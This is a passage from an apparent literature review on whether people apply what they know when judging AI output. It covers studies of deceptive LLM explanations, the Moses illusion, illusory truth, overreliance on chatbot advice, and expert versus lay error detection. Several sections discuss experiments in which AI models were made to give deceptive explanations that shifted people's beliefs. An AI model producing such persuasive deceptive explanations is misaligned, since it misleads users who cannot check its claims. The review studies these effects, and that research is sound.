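The order of the questions may explain even the loss of advantage. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), the published version of the headline experiment, makes clear that participants rated their knowledge after the AI's feedback. Someone who has just read about a bus tour, and believed it, may feel better informed about Planned Parenthood than a minute earlier. Belief in the false headline would then raise the knowledge rating, instead of knowledge affecting belief.

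The ratings also concern topics, which are much broader than the facts that determine whether a headline is true. Participants rated their knowledge at an average of 2.71 for the topics of false headlines and 2.28 for the topics of true ones, although nobody can know the details of an event that never happened. They were presumably rating how closely they followed Joe Biden or the war in Ukraine. Danry and colleagues call for comparing the ratings with an objective test of knowledge.

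### Familiarity with fake news

Loth and colleagues asked their 1,054 participants how familiar they were with fake news. Participants did not rate their expertise in any domain, but the researchers conclude that domain expertise predicts accuracy. Familiarity with fake news had a correlation of 0.35 with accuracy in judging authorship and 0.29 with accuracy in judging authenticity. Only the second correlation concerns falsehood detection.

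Familiarity with fake news is a kind of media literacy. A person may know about clickbait and invented quotations without knowing whether a particular minister resigned last week. They might notice a suspicious style, or they might be more suspicious of everything. Suspicion alone could explain much of the correlation for authorship, because machines wrote about 98% of the texts and a participant who always moved the slider towards "machine" would have looked very accurate.

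It is also unclear how many people the correlations are based on. The paper reports 2,318 judgements, or about two per participant, but also says that every participant judged at least five texts. For political orientation, it reports a correlation of −0.10 with p = 0.12, which corresponds to about 240 data points. With 1,054 participants, p would be about 0.001. An earlier paper, *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), reported the same three correlations, to two decimal places, from 154 participants and 918 judgements. The two papers should therefore count as one result until someone shows otherwise. The earlier paper also lists domain expertise among the factors that could distort its analysis, which makes little sense if familiarity with fake news already measured expertise.

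The platform asked participants how familiar they were with the topic of each text. Topic familiarity is closer to subject knowledge, but the paper gives no results for it.

### Better questions and short tests

Self-report works better when the question is narrower. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) asked participants before the tasks whether they already knew any of the answers, so that those questions could be replaced. No one said they did. Participants who later accepted a wrong answer from ChatGPT were therefore not, as far as they could tell, ignoring an answer they already knew. Some of the tasks were maths problems, though, which people can solve without knowing the answer in advance. The question takes seconds and is about the particular item, but it doesn't identify people who are wrong about what they know.

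A short test avoids relying on participants' own estimates of what they know. The 24 participants in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), most of them novices in machine learning, took a five-question quiz on its basics before working with an AI. The researchers also measured how well participants' confidence matched their accuracy, using the Brier score, which here runs from 0 for confident correct answers to 2 for confident wrong ones. Such a quiz can show whether someone has learned the basics of a subject, but not whether they know the fact behind a particular error, unless one of the questions covers it.

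Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to estimate what they would score on similar questions in each subject. The median estimates ranged from 30% for subjects such as high school physics to 45% for subjects such as high school world history. These estimates were modest and probably realistic, since crowd workers without specialist knowledge had scored 35% on similar questions in earlier research. The researchers compared participants who expected to score above 50% in a subject with those who expected less. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the AUC was 0.600 for the more confident group and 0.579 for the less confident group, and the researchers found no evidence of a real difference. They found no effect of self-rated expertise in the PaLM 2 experiments either.

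This result could mean that knowledge didn't help people judge the AI's answers, or that people's self-ratings didn't reflect what they knew. Nobody tested whether the confident group knew more.

### Answers given after seeing the AI's answer

The same experiments also measured participants' knowledge more directly, by having 200 of the 301 participants answer the questions themselves. Each of them received 40 questions from a pool of 350 taken from MMLU, a standard test of language models. The pool covered ten subjects, at levels from high school to professional. For each question, participants first judged the AI's answer and then chose their own from four options. They were instructed to use both their own knowledge and the AI's response.

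Participants were almost as accurate as the AI. With GPT-3.5, they were right 51% of the time and the AI 52%. With PaLM 2, they were right 45% of the time and the AI 47%. The similarity is unsurprising, since 82% of their answers agreed with the AI's. When they disagreed, participants were right 33% of the time and the AI 39%.

Choosing a different answer amounts to calling the AI's answer false, so these figures give a rough hit rate and false-alarm rate. If the AI was right on about half of all questions, participants overruled about 22% of its wrong answers (hits) and 14% of its right ones (false alarms). That gives a d′ of about 0.3, in line with the AUC from their probability estimates.

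The 33% shows that overruling the AI did not help on average, but participants did have some knowledge. A participant who overrules a right answer is bound to be wrong, so all of the successes came from the 61% of cases in which the AI was wrong. In those cases, participants picked the right answer about 54% of the time (33 divided by 61), compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three remaining options. Participants who overruled a wrong answer therefore often knew something about the right one, or could at least eliminate an option, but participants also overruled many right answers.

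The crowd workers' score of 35% gives a rough idea of how much of the poor detection was due to missing knowledge. Guessing among four options yields 25%, so if people either know an answer or guess, a score of 35% implies that they know about 13% of the answers. Under the simple model from the first section, the hit rate could then exceed the false-alarm rate by at most 13 percentage points, even if participants used everything they knew. The actual difference was about 7 or 8 points. On these assumptions, detection would have been somewhat better with perfect attention, but still poor.

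The estimate is crude because it uses a knowledge score from other people and a different selection of questions, and because real participants often have partial knowledge, such as being sure that one option is wrong. But it is consistent with the study's design. The researchers expected most participants to lack the expertise to answer unaided, and so to rely mainly on the AI's explanation. Under those conditions, an AUC of 0.59 mostly measures how well explanations reveal a model's errors to people who can't check them, and is little evidence of how well a chemist would catch a chemistry error.

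The participants' answers alone cannot establish this because participants gave them after seeing the AI's. The measure is supposed to separate people who lacked the knowledge from people who had it but didn't use it, and answers given after advice don't distinguish the two. A participant who knows that the answer is C might read a fluent argument for A and choose A. That answer would be recorded as wrong, just as it would be for someone who had never heard of the subject. The 82% agreement likewise includes people who knew the answer, people who would have guessed the same one, and people who deferred to the AI.

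AI advice can also hide participants' ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants answered six difficult questions about films, chosen because the AI was likely to invent answers to them. Some participants could consult the AI, a control group could not, and everyone could decline to answer. People with access to the AI were less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when its advice was wrong and accuracy earned a reward. Someone who saw only their final answers could easily take their confident mistakes for misconceptions they already had.

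### A verdict without the explanation

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by collecting a verdict from a rater who has not seen the AI's explanation. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) build a measure on this idea in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. A rater, who may be a person or another AI, first sees a question and the AI's answer without its explanation, and gives a baseline verdict on whether the answer is right. A rater then judges the answer together with the explanation. The measure sorts cases into four cells by whether the answer is correct and whether the baseline verdict is correct.

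| | Baseline verdict wrong | Baseline verdict right |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer wrong | FP: the rater accepted a wrong answer | TN: the rater rejected a wrong answer |
| AI's answer right | FN: the rater rejected a right answer | TP: the rater accepted a right answer |

For each cell, Zhu and colleagues calculate v, the share of verdicts that are correct once the rater has the explanation. Balanced verifiability is the plain average of the four shares:

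v_bal = ¼ × (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

A rater who accepts every answer after reading the explanation scores 0, 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.5 however often the AI is right. A rater who ignores the explanations and always repeats the baseline verdict scores 0, 1, 0 and 1, which also averages 0.5. To score above 0.5, raters must correct their wrong baseline verdicts at a higher average rate across the cells than they reverse their correct ones.

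v_TN is close to a conditional detection rate. The TN cell contains wrong answers that the rater could already reject, and v_TN is the share of these that the rater still rejects after reading an argument for the answer. A low v_TN would mean that explanations lead raters to abandon correct verdicts.

A correct baseline verdict is still weaker evidence of knowledge than a knowledge check, because a rater who is guessing has an even chance of being right. A rater who knows 30% of the relevant facts and flips a coin for the rest would get 65% of the baseline verdicts right on average, but fewer than half of those correct verdicts would rest on knowledge. If the rater later abandons one of the lucky guesses, v_TN falls even though the rater had no knowledge of that fact to use.

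### What the human participants did

Zhu and colleagues asked 19 university students to judge whether an AI had solved maths problems correctly. The study used 40 problems from MATH500, a set of competition-level problems, and the AI's answer was wrong for half of them. Each student judged eight problems with only the AI's answer and eight with its explanation as well. They had up to four minutes per problem, couldn't use scratch paper or a calculator, and were paid more for higher accuracy. Their verdicts were correct 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% of the time with them.

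The difference is about four verdicts out of roughly 150 in each condition, so it could easily be chance. Explanations did not appear to help these students, but the study is too small to show that they did harm.

The students' scores are high. If they were equally good at judging right and wrong answers, a score of 83.6% corresponds to a d′ of nearly 2, compared with about 0.3 for the participants of Steyvers and colleagues. The students probably did well partly because they could work out many of the answers themselves and partly because of how the researchers chose them. Applicants had to judge six AI solutions, identify the faulty step in any wrong one, and get at least five of the six right, including the one easier problem. This test selected for mathematical ability and skill at catching AI errors, so the result does not describe students in general or the public.

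The human study also can't provide a conditional detection rate, because no student judged the same problem both with and without the explanation. It therefore can't show a student rejecting a wrong answer and then accepting it after reading the explanation. The researchers sorted the problems into the four cells, ten in each, but they used the baseline verdicts of AI raters, which are weak evidence of what the students could do. Agreement between the students and the AI raters on bare answers was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.065 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The AI raters misjudged half of the problems without an explanation, yet the students must have judged at least about two-thirds of those correctly to reach 83.6% overall.

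### What rests on AI raters

The paper's broader findings come entirely from three small AI models used as raters (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). The paper found that more accurate models don't give explanations that make their errors easier to catch. Changing an explanation's style doesn't reliably help raters catch errors, but adding outside information does.

The pattern is clearest on the factual questions from MMLU. DeepSeek-V3 answered 83% of them correctly. When the AI raters had rejected one of its wrong answers shown without an explanation, they rejected it again only 27.5% of the time after reading the explanation. For OLMo2-7B, a much weaker model that answered 56% correctly, they did so 84.4% of the time. If people behaved in the same way, a capable model's explanations would often lead readers to abandon a correct first judgement.

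These figures may not measure persuasion alone. The AI raters could reason in writing for up to 256 tokens (very roughly 200 words) before giving the baseline verdict, but had to answer yes or no at once when given the explanation. Some of the lost verdicts may therefore be due to the lack of written reasoning. Zhu and colleagues chose this combination because it matched the students' verdicts most closely, with kappas of about 0.5. That comparison covered only the 40 maths problems, so nobody has checked whether the AI raters resemble people on questions of fact.

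Some comparisons between models also involve very few wrong answers. On MATH500, DeepSeek-V3 answered 98.5% of the 200 sampled questions correctly, so half of its balanced verifiability score depends on how raters judged just three wrong answers. The MMLU figure is more reliable because it comes from about 33 wrong answers. Those errors were probably harder to catch than a weaker model's typical mistakes.

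The attempts to improve explanations are more informative about missing knowledge. In one method, a model compared its solution with several alternative solutions to the same problem and rewrote the explanation to point out where they disagreed. This raised balanced verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08 for all three models tested, on both sets of maths problems. It did not reliably help with factual questions. The method that worked for those was having a stronger model check each claim and insert a note beside any that was false or that it could not verify. This raised the scores by 0.03 to 0.09.

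The contrast makes sense if raters need a way to check the disputed point. A rater who learns that step four of a calculation is doubtful can redo it, but learning that a date is doubtful doesn't help a rater work out the correct date. Human readers may well have the same difficulty, but these experiments did not include any.

### The same person before and after

Researchers can tell whether an explanation overrode what someone knew only if they have that person's judgement of the same item from before the explanation. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants gave a probability for the AI's answer before and after interacting with the AI. They moved towards the answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to resist errors. However, the study found no evidence that people who consulted the AI were more accurate than the AI alone.

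The experiment by Danry and colleagues contains a similar record, since participants rated every statement before the AI gave its verdict. The researchers used these first ratings to measure how far beliefs moved. Deceptive explanations moved ratings further than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. Part of that difference may reflect what people already knew. If a participant is already sure that a true headline is true, an honest explanation that agrees can barely raise the rating, while a deceptive one that disagrees can lower it a lot.

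The first ratings could also serve as a measure of knowledge, and the data are public. A researcher could select the false headlines that a participant initially rated close to "definitely false" and count how many the participant still rejected after a deceptive explanation. This would give a rough conditional detection rate for each kind of feedback. The rate would include headlines that people rejected because they sounded absurd, such as the one claiming that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay. It would probably also be somewhat too high, because the slider for the revised rating started at the participant's first answer, so a participant who didn't move it would be counted as still rejecting the headline.

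## Missing errors in spite of knowing better

People can know a fact and still not notice when a sentence contradicts it. Psychologists have often studied this failure by asking people how many animals of each species Moses took aboard the ark. People usually answer "two", even though many of them know that Noah built the ark in the Bible. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this effect, now called the Moses illusion, in 1981.

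### Counting only what each person knew

*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) recounts a study in which Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. Participants still gave the "Moses" answer 52.3% of the time across four such questions, although they had the relevant knowledge.

Researchers check whether participants knew better by asking them a plain question about each fact, such as "Who took two animals of each kind on the Ark?" If a participant can't name Noah, the researchers leave the Moses question out of that participant's score. Suppose someone misses 6 of 10 distorted questions, and the check shows that she lacked the fact for 4 of those 6 but knew all the others. Her pooled detection rate, across all 10 questions, is 40%. Her conditional detection rate, across the 6 questions whose facts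 she knew, is 4 out of 6, or 67%. She missed only two errors in spite of knowing better.

Without a check on the same people, the data allow only a rough estimate. In their first experiment, Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice trivia questions, half of them distorted. Every question included the options "don't know" and "can't say", and "can't say" was the right answer to the distorted ones. Students gave the Moses answer to 49% of the distorted questions and chose "can't say" for 39%. They also chose "can't say" for 11% of the normal questions. Together, the two "can't say" rates give a d′ of about 1.

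The researchers did not test what these 98 students knew, but 120 people from the same student population had answered plain questions about the facts and were right 69.7% of the time. The 98 students therefore probably lacked about 30% of the facts. If every missing fact led to a Moses answer, the students still missed 26% of the errors they had the knowledge to catch. If none did, they missed 70%. Speckmann and Unkelbach added a knowledge check in their next experiment.

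### Why people miss what they know

The miss rate depends heavily on how the error is presented. In a second version of their task, Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements for participants to judge true or false, and moved the wrong name to the front of the sentence. Misses fell to 26.5%. Most experiments on AI text resemble this version because they also ask participants for a judgment. Someone who uses a chatbot to find out something else is more like a participant answering the original question about the number of animals, and may miss more errors.

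The position of the wrong name seems to matter as well as the task. *Moses and the Ark*, a doctoral thesis by Büttner (2002), tabulates two decades of these experiments. In one, Brédart and Modolo used sentences that open with "It was". Participants missed 9% of the errors when the wrong name was in that opening phrase and 34% when it came later in the sentence.

Wrong names are harder to catch when they are closely related to the correct ones. Van Oostendorp and de Mul found that participants missed 29% of closely related wrong names and 16% of more distant ones. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon, the illusion disappeared. A chatbot that gets a name wrong will probably produce one from the right subject and period, so its errors may often be harder to catch.

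People often miss errors even when the relevant fact is fresh in their memory, so forgetting is not the main problem. Reder and Kusbit had some participants study the relevant facts just before the task. Studying made them faster and more accurate at answering questions, but it barely helped them notice errors. They gave the Moses answer 31% of the time when they had studied the fact and 35% when they had not. Reder and her colleagues explain this by partial matching, in which people compare only parts of a sentence with what they remember. "Moses", "animals" and "ark" together match the story closely enough that people miss the error.

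If so, closer reading should help, and it does somewhat. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans asked participants to decide whether questions were accurately phrased. Participants told to focus on accuracy missed 18% of the errors, compared with 33% for those told to weigh speed and accuracy equally. Financial incentives helped less. Speckmann and Unkelbach let participants win or lose money on their answers and found only a small reduction in the illusion. They conclude that lack of motivation does not cause it.

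Some people who miss an error may still half-notice it. In *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025), people who gave the wrong answer were less confident than usual, even when they had little opportunity to deliberate. The brain recordings described earlier, made while people read AI text, showed no sign of this when readers failed to recognise a falsehood. The two studies used different measures and materials, so they don't directly contradict each other. A researcher who records only verdicts would miss a drop in confidence.

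### Repeated statements

Repetition can also lead people to believe things that contradict what they know. In the usual experiment, participants first read some statements and rate them, for example on how interesting they are. Later they judge whether these statements and some new ones are true. They call the repeated statements true more often than the new ones.

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised belief even in false statements that participants had the knowledge to reject. They measured knowledge by how many people in a separate group knew each fact and by checking what each participant knew. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition raised belief only when people did not know the answer.

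The two accounts of this effect mentioned in the first section make different predictions. Let K be the chance that a reader retrieves the relevant fact, F the chance that the reader relies on how easy the statement is to process, and G the chance of guessing "true" when neither settles the matter. If knowledge takes priority, the chance of believing a false statement is

(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F)G]

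If ease of processing takes priority, it is

F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

Suppose a reader has a 90% chance of knowing the relevant fact (K) and a 50% chance of guessing "true" when using neither knowledge nor ease of reading (G). Suppose also that repetition raises the chance of relying on ease (F) from 10% to 20%. If knowledge takes priority, belief in the falsehood rises from 5.5% to 6%. If ease takes priority, it rises from 14.5% to 24%. Fazio and colleagues found that the second account fitted their data better, which would mean that repetition can also mislead well-informed readers.

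Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, challenge that conclusion. They reanalysed seven data sets from six papers, including the one by Fazio and colleagues, with a model that allows false statements to be harder to check against memory than true ones. The two accounts then did about equally well. (The same allowance had kept *Multinomial Models of the Repetition-Based Truth Effect* from ruling out the first account.)

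Shechter and Klauer then ran an experiment to distinguish between the two accounts. Their 198 participants judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and falsehoods so implausible that almost anyone could reject them. Repetition raised belief in all three, but least in the implausible falsehoods (an effect size of 0.17, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for true statements). Only the account in which knowledge takes priority fitted these results.

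A second experiment, with 126 students, gave less clear results. Before each statement, the students read either a helpful hint or an irrelevant one. For example, they read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not before seeing a statement about which of the two flies without an engine. Helpful hints made students much better at telling true from false, but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The account in which knowledge takes priority again fit the data better than its rival, but neither fit well.

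Repetition can sway people who know better, but the effect is small when the falsehood is obvious, and it may depend on what people are doing as they read. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) report in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* that the effect does not appear when people focus on whether the statements are accurate.

### How a knowledge check can mislead

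Part of this dispute is about the knowledge check. Fazio and colleagues showed each participant the true and the false version of a statement and asked which was correct. Shechter and Klauer argue that this is easier than judging the false version alone, because seeing the true version helps participants recall the fact. A participant could therefore pass the check on a fact they would not have recalled during the main task. The researchers would then record a failure to use knowledge when the participant had failed to retrieve it. This matters for AI text because readers usually see only the false version.

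The measure based on a separate group is even looser. Fazio and colleagues counted a falsehood as "known" if at least 60% of that group answered correctly, so for some of these statements up to 40% of people may not have known the fact. An open question such as "Who took two animals of each kind on the Ark?" is a stricter test than a choice between two versions, though it also contains reminders.

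The timing of a knowledge check can also distort its results in the opposite direction. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), participants answered general-knowledge questions two weeks before they read stories that contained errors, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a later test, they repeated errors from the stories, even on questions they had answered correctly and with the highest level of confidence before reading. Knowing a fact beforehand did not make them less likely to pick up an error about it.

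If the researchers had tested knowledge only after the stories, some of these people would have looked as if they had never known who invented the light bulb. Researchers who check knowledge after the main task can therefore discard the cases they are looking for, in which a falsehood overrode what someone knew. Checking beforehand avoids this but may alert participants to the facts that matter, though a two-week gap makes that less likely.

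### Reasoning problems with an AI at hand

None of these experiments involved AI, but two recent sets of experiments did, and they also offer evidence on whether people use what they know. In both, participants answered questions with an AI's help. The experiments therefore measured overreliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong answers, rather than how well participants judged finished statements.

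In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people. They used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The right answer is 5 cents. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

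Anyone who can add can check a proposed answer to such problems, so most participants could have caught the AI's errors. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, participants often could not have checked the AI's answers to professional-level questions.

Shaw and Nave secretly controlled whether the AI gave right or wrong answers. Their first experiment had 359 participants in a laboratory and, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, another 81 online. People followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. If rejecting the advice counts as calling it false, the hit rate was about 20% and the false-alarm rate 7%, which gives a d′ of 0.6 and a strong tendency to believe (c is about 1.1).

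The 79.8% includes people who would have given the same wrong answer, such as 10 cents, without the AI, because many people get these problems wrong unaided. The effect on accuracy is better evidence that people miss errors they could have caught. Wrong advice consistently lowered accuracy, so some people who would otherwise have found the right answer gave a wrong one. Neither time pressure nor rewards for accuracy removed this effect.

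Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with little scrutiny. They found it was more common among people who trusted AI more, had lower fluid intelligence (roughly, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), or were less inclined to think hard. The link with fluid intelligence suggests that the term covers some people who would have struggled with the problem anyway, as well as those who could have solved it but didn't try.

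### What an AI-free control group reveals

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro used a control group that answered the same questions without seeing any AI output. Their paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, is the study with six film questions described earlier. It reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. The questions were about small visual details, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They expected few of these details to appear in online text, and the AI they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong.

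In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The AI tool sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded AI answers, and refusals fell from 44% to 3%. The third experiment introduced payments for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the fourth, the researchers also reminded these participants of the payments at every question. Its results show where the refusals went:

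| Fourth experiment (843 people) | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI available, payment | 16% | 8% | 76% |

In the pooled unpaid groups from the last three experiments, people without AI were right 27.5% of the time and people with AI 9.2%. The fall in refusals cannot explain this drop, since declining to answer never counted as a right answer. Nor did the AI only fill gaps in participants' knowledge, because people who could answer a question would then have kept answering it correctly.

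Random assignment makes it possible to say more. The two groups should have been about equally able to answer the questions unaided, so

share right with AI = share right without AI − answers displaced + answers gained

An answer is displaced if someone would have been right alone but is wrong with the AI. Accuracy was 18.3 percentage points lower with the AI, so the AI displaced right answers to at least 18.3% of the questions, or at least two-thirds of those that participants would have got right alone. If the AI also led some people to right answers they would otherwise have missed, it must have displaced more.

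Participants with AI were also far more confident. In the third experiment, which measured confidence, unpaid participants averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it, so those with AI evidently did not feel they were giving up a better answer.

### Why it cannot show who knew

A control group shows what participants as a group would have known without the AI, but not what each person knew, because each participant answers in only one condition. Suppose a participant with access to the AI repeats its false claim that a character drives a Fiat 500. That participant may have remembered the right car and accepted the AI's answer anyway, or may never have seen the film. The data don't distinguish these cases, so researchers cannot calculate any one person's conditional detection rate or find out how people who stuck with what they knew differ from those who didn't.

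People who ask for advice probably know less to begin with than people who don't, so comparing the two groups would not solve this problem. In the fifth experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside every question, so participants did not choose whether to see it. Among unpaid participants, 7% of answers were right with the advice on screen, compared with 27% without it.

A right answer in the control group is also weak evidence of knowledge, because the scoring was generous. The researchers accepted "green", "brown" or "blue" for the turtle, and "a car" as well as the correct model, a Toyota Aygo, for the character's vehicle. Someone who had never seen either film could easily get both right. If that person would have written "a car" without the AI but copied "a Fiat 500" from it, they lost a point without giving up anything they knew. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude more cautiously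 that people abandoned answers "they knew, or could have reached". The 18.3 points therefore include both lost knowledge and lost guesses, in unknown proportions.

The effects of payment provide some evidence that people could have given better answers than they did. In the fourth and fifth experiments, paying for accuracy closed about a third of the gap between people with and without AI. In the fourth, it raised the accuracy of people with AI from 11% to 16%, although the advice was the same. Payment did not raise accuracy among people without AI in these two experiments, so it does not seem to have made people try harder to remember or look up the answers. It probably led people with AI to disregard its advice more often. In the fourth experiment, paid participants also asked for advice less often, on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. The third experiment fits this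 explanation less well, since payment improved accuracy both with and without AI.

### What the choice of questions rules out

Following an AI's advice usually makes sense if the AI knows more than the user. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI got wrong, so participants could not have been giving up their own answers for better ones. But the participants did not know that the AI was nearly always wrong. Someone whose own assistant is usually right has a reason to trust a similar tool, particularly on a question about an obscure film, so the result does not show that their trust was careless.

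Sensitivity also can't be measured in these experiments because they included almost no correct advice. There is no false-alarm rate, and no way to tell whether participants would have accepted right answers more readily than wrong ones. Shaw and Nave included both kinds of advice and found that people accepted right answers only slightly more readily.

The film questions also don't show how an up-to-date assistant affects overall accuracy. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash these questions in July 2026, all three models got the character's car wrong but were often right about the other films.

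## Experts compared with non-experts

If missing knowledge explains many poor scores, people who know a field should catch more of an AI's errors in it. To test this, a researcher would give specialists and outsiders the same AI text, ask both groups the same question about it, and score their answers against an independent verdict. Researchers rarely do all of this. Often the specialists supply the verdict themselves, or the two groups answer different questions.

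### When the experts set the verdict

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, an online health service. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no", and the researchers used these ratings to label answers as high or low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 lay adults each read ten answers by GPT-3 or by doctors, without knowing which were which. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones, and 81% of the doctors' answers.

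If low-accuracy answers count as false, the hit rate for the AI's answers was 13% and the false-alarm rate was 5%. That gives a d′ of about 0.5 and a very strong tendency to believe the answers (c is about 1.4). Many errors of this kind contain nothing that would alert a lay reader. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 replied in one sentence that it might. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drain.

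The experiment does not show how much better physicians would have done, because nobody scored them. The physicians who set the labels agree with them by definition. The labels are looser than "true" and "false", since three ratings of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough to make an answer low accuracy. These physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Some of the low ratings may therefore reflect distrust of AI.

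Expert ratings also serve as the standard for correctness in *Unreflected Acceptance* (2023), in which students used ChatGPT to solve physics questions and rated 165 of its answers. The students considered 47% of the answers correct, compared with about 22% for expert physicists. The paper reports that students accepted 91% of the correct answers (the true-positive rate) and gives a false-positive rate of 57%. It describes the 57% as the share of all answers that students believed and experts rated wrong, which is impossible if students believed only 47% of all answers.

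The numbers do fit if 57% is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Out of every 100 answers, students would have accepted 20 of the 22 correct ones and 27 of the 78 wrong ones. They would then have believed about 35% of the wrong answers, which is still a lot but far less than 57%, and rejected the rest or rated them as neutral.

### The same answers in front of both groups

*Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about drug treatment, comes closer to a direct comparison. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert looked for factual errors in the same 70 chatbot answers and 70 physician answers.

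| Evaluator | Chatbot answers flagged as containing an error | Physician answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Expert | 55.7% | 17.1% |

The expert flagged the most answers, but the beginner flagged more of the chatbot's answers than the advanced evaluator did. With one evaluator at each level, such differences may come from the individuals and not from their experience. The flags also weren't checked against independent labels, which are needed to calculate a hit rate. The expert flagged three times as many physician answers as the beginner, either because the expert noticed real slips or because the expert was stricter.

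The three evaluators often disagreed about which answers contained errors (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.486, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), yet each preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time. Choosing the better of two answers seems to take much less expertise than telling whether a single answer contains a false statement, and chatbot users usually see only one answer.

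*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) had more raters but asked the two groups different questions. Five physicians and ten lay people read the same 90 answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. None of the raters knew which model had written which answer. The physicians rated medical accuracy, completeness and potential harm, among other things. The lay people rated how trustworthy, understandable and actionable the answers were.

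The physicians' ratings clearly separated the models, while the lay people rated all three about equally well. The lay people may have missed differences in accuracy, but nobody asked them about accuracy. A lay reader might suspect a mistake in an answer and still call the answer trustworthy because it recommends seeing a doctor, so the ratings cannot show which group detected more errors.

Even if experts and non-experts had answered the same question about accuracy, the researchers would have learned little about how well either group detects invented facts, because the answers contained so few. The physicians had the option to flag hallucinated facts in every answer, and they did so in one of 450 ratings. As models improve, a random sample of their answers may contain too few errors to test anyone, and researchers will have to search for errors or plant them.

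### Students and programmers

Students are useful participants because they know some parts of a subject and not others. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), 102 first- and second-year physics students rated ChatGPT's answers to three mechanics questions and a sample solution to each. All of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, imprecise, incomplete or misleading. The students rated the sample solution best on the easy and medium questions, and the gap was wider among those who said they knew the topic better. The hardest question was about fluid dynamics, which was new to most of them, and there they rated one of ChatGPT's answers as highly as the sample solution.

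This is some of the better evidence that knowledge matters, because the same people did worse where they knew less. It isn't conclusive, since the students rated their own knowledge, and ChatGPT's answer to the hardest question may have been more convincing than its others.

Students who have studied the material can do very well. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four solutions by GPT-5.1 to multiple-choice questions from standard tests of basic physics. Two of the solutions were wrong, and the errors were the model's own. All the students had taken or were taking a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. They rejected the wrong solutions 92% of the time and the right ones 21% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 2.2 and a slight tendency to doubt. (One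 sentence in the paper says that they were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, but its counts show the opposite.)

The questions tested basic concepts, so many of the students could probably have answered them unaided. The students were probably also alert to errors, since they answered a survey question about how confident they were at detecting AI hallucinations before they saw any solutions. The result rests on two wrong solutions, and the study had no comparison group of people who had never studied physics.

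Experienced programmers did less well in an earlier study. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) checked 517 answers that the free version of ChatGPT had given to questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and found errors in 52% of them. They then asked 12 people with at least three years of programming experience, most of them students, to assess some of these answers. The participants identified 60.66% of the wrong answers, although they could search the web, read documentation and run the code.

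Kabir and colleagues asked their 12 participants why they had missed errors, and six blamed a lack of expertise. Yet the researchers found no significant link between missing errors and participants' self-rated familiarity with the topic. This is weak evidence against a link, because participants judged only 56 ChatGPT answers, including correct ones. They could also skip any question on an unfamiliar topic, which removed many of the cases where they should have been most likely to miss errors.

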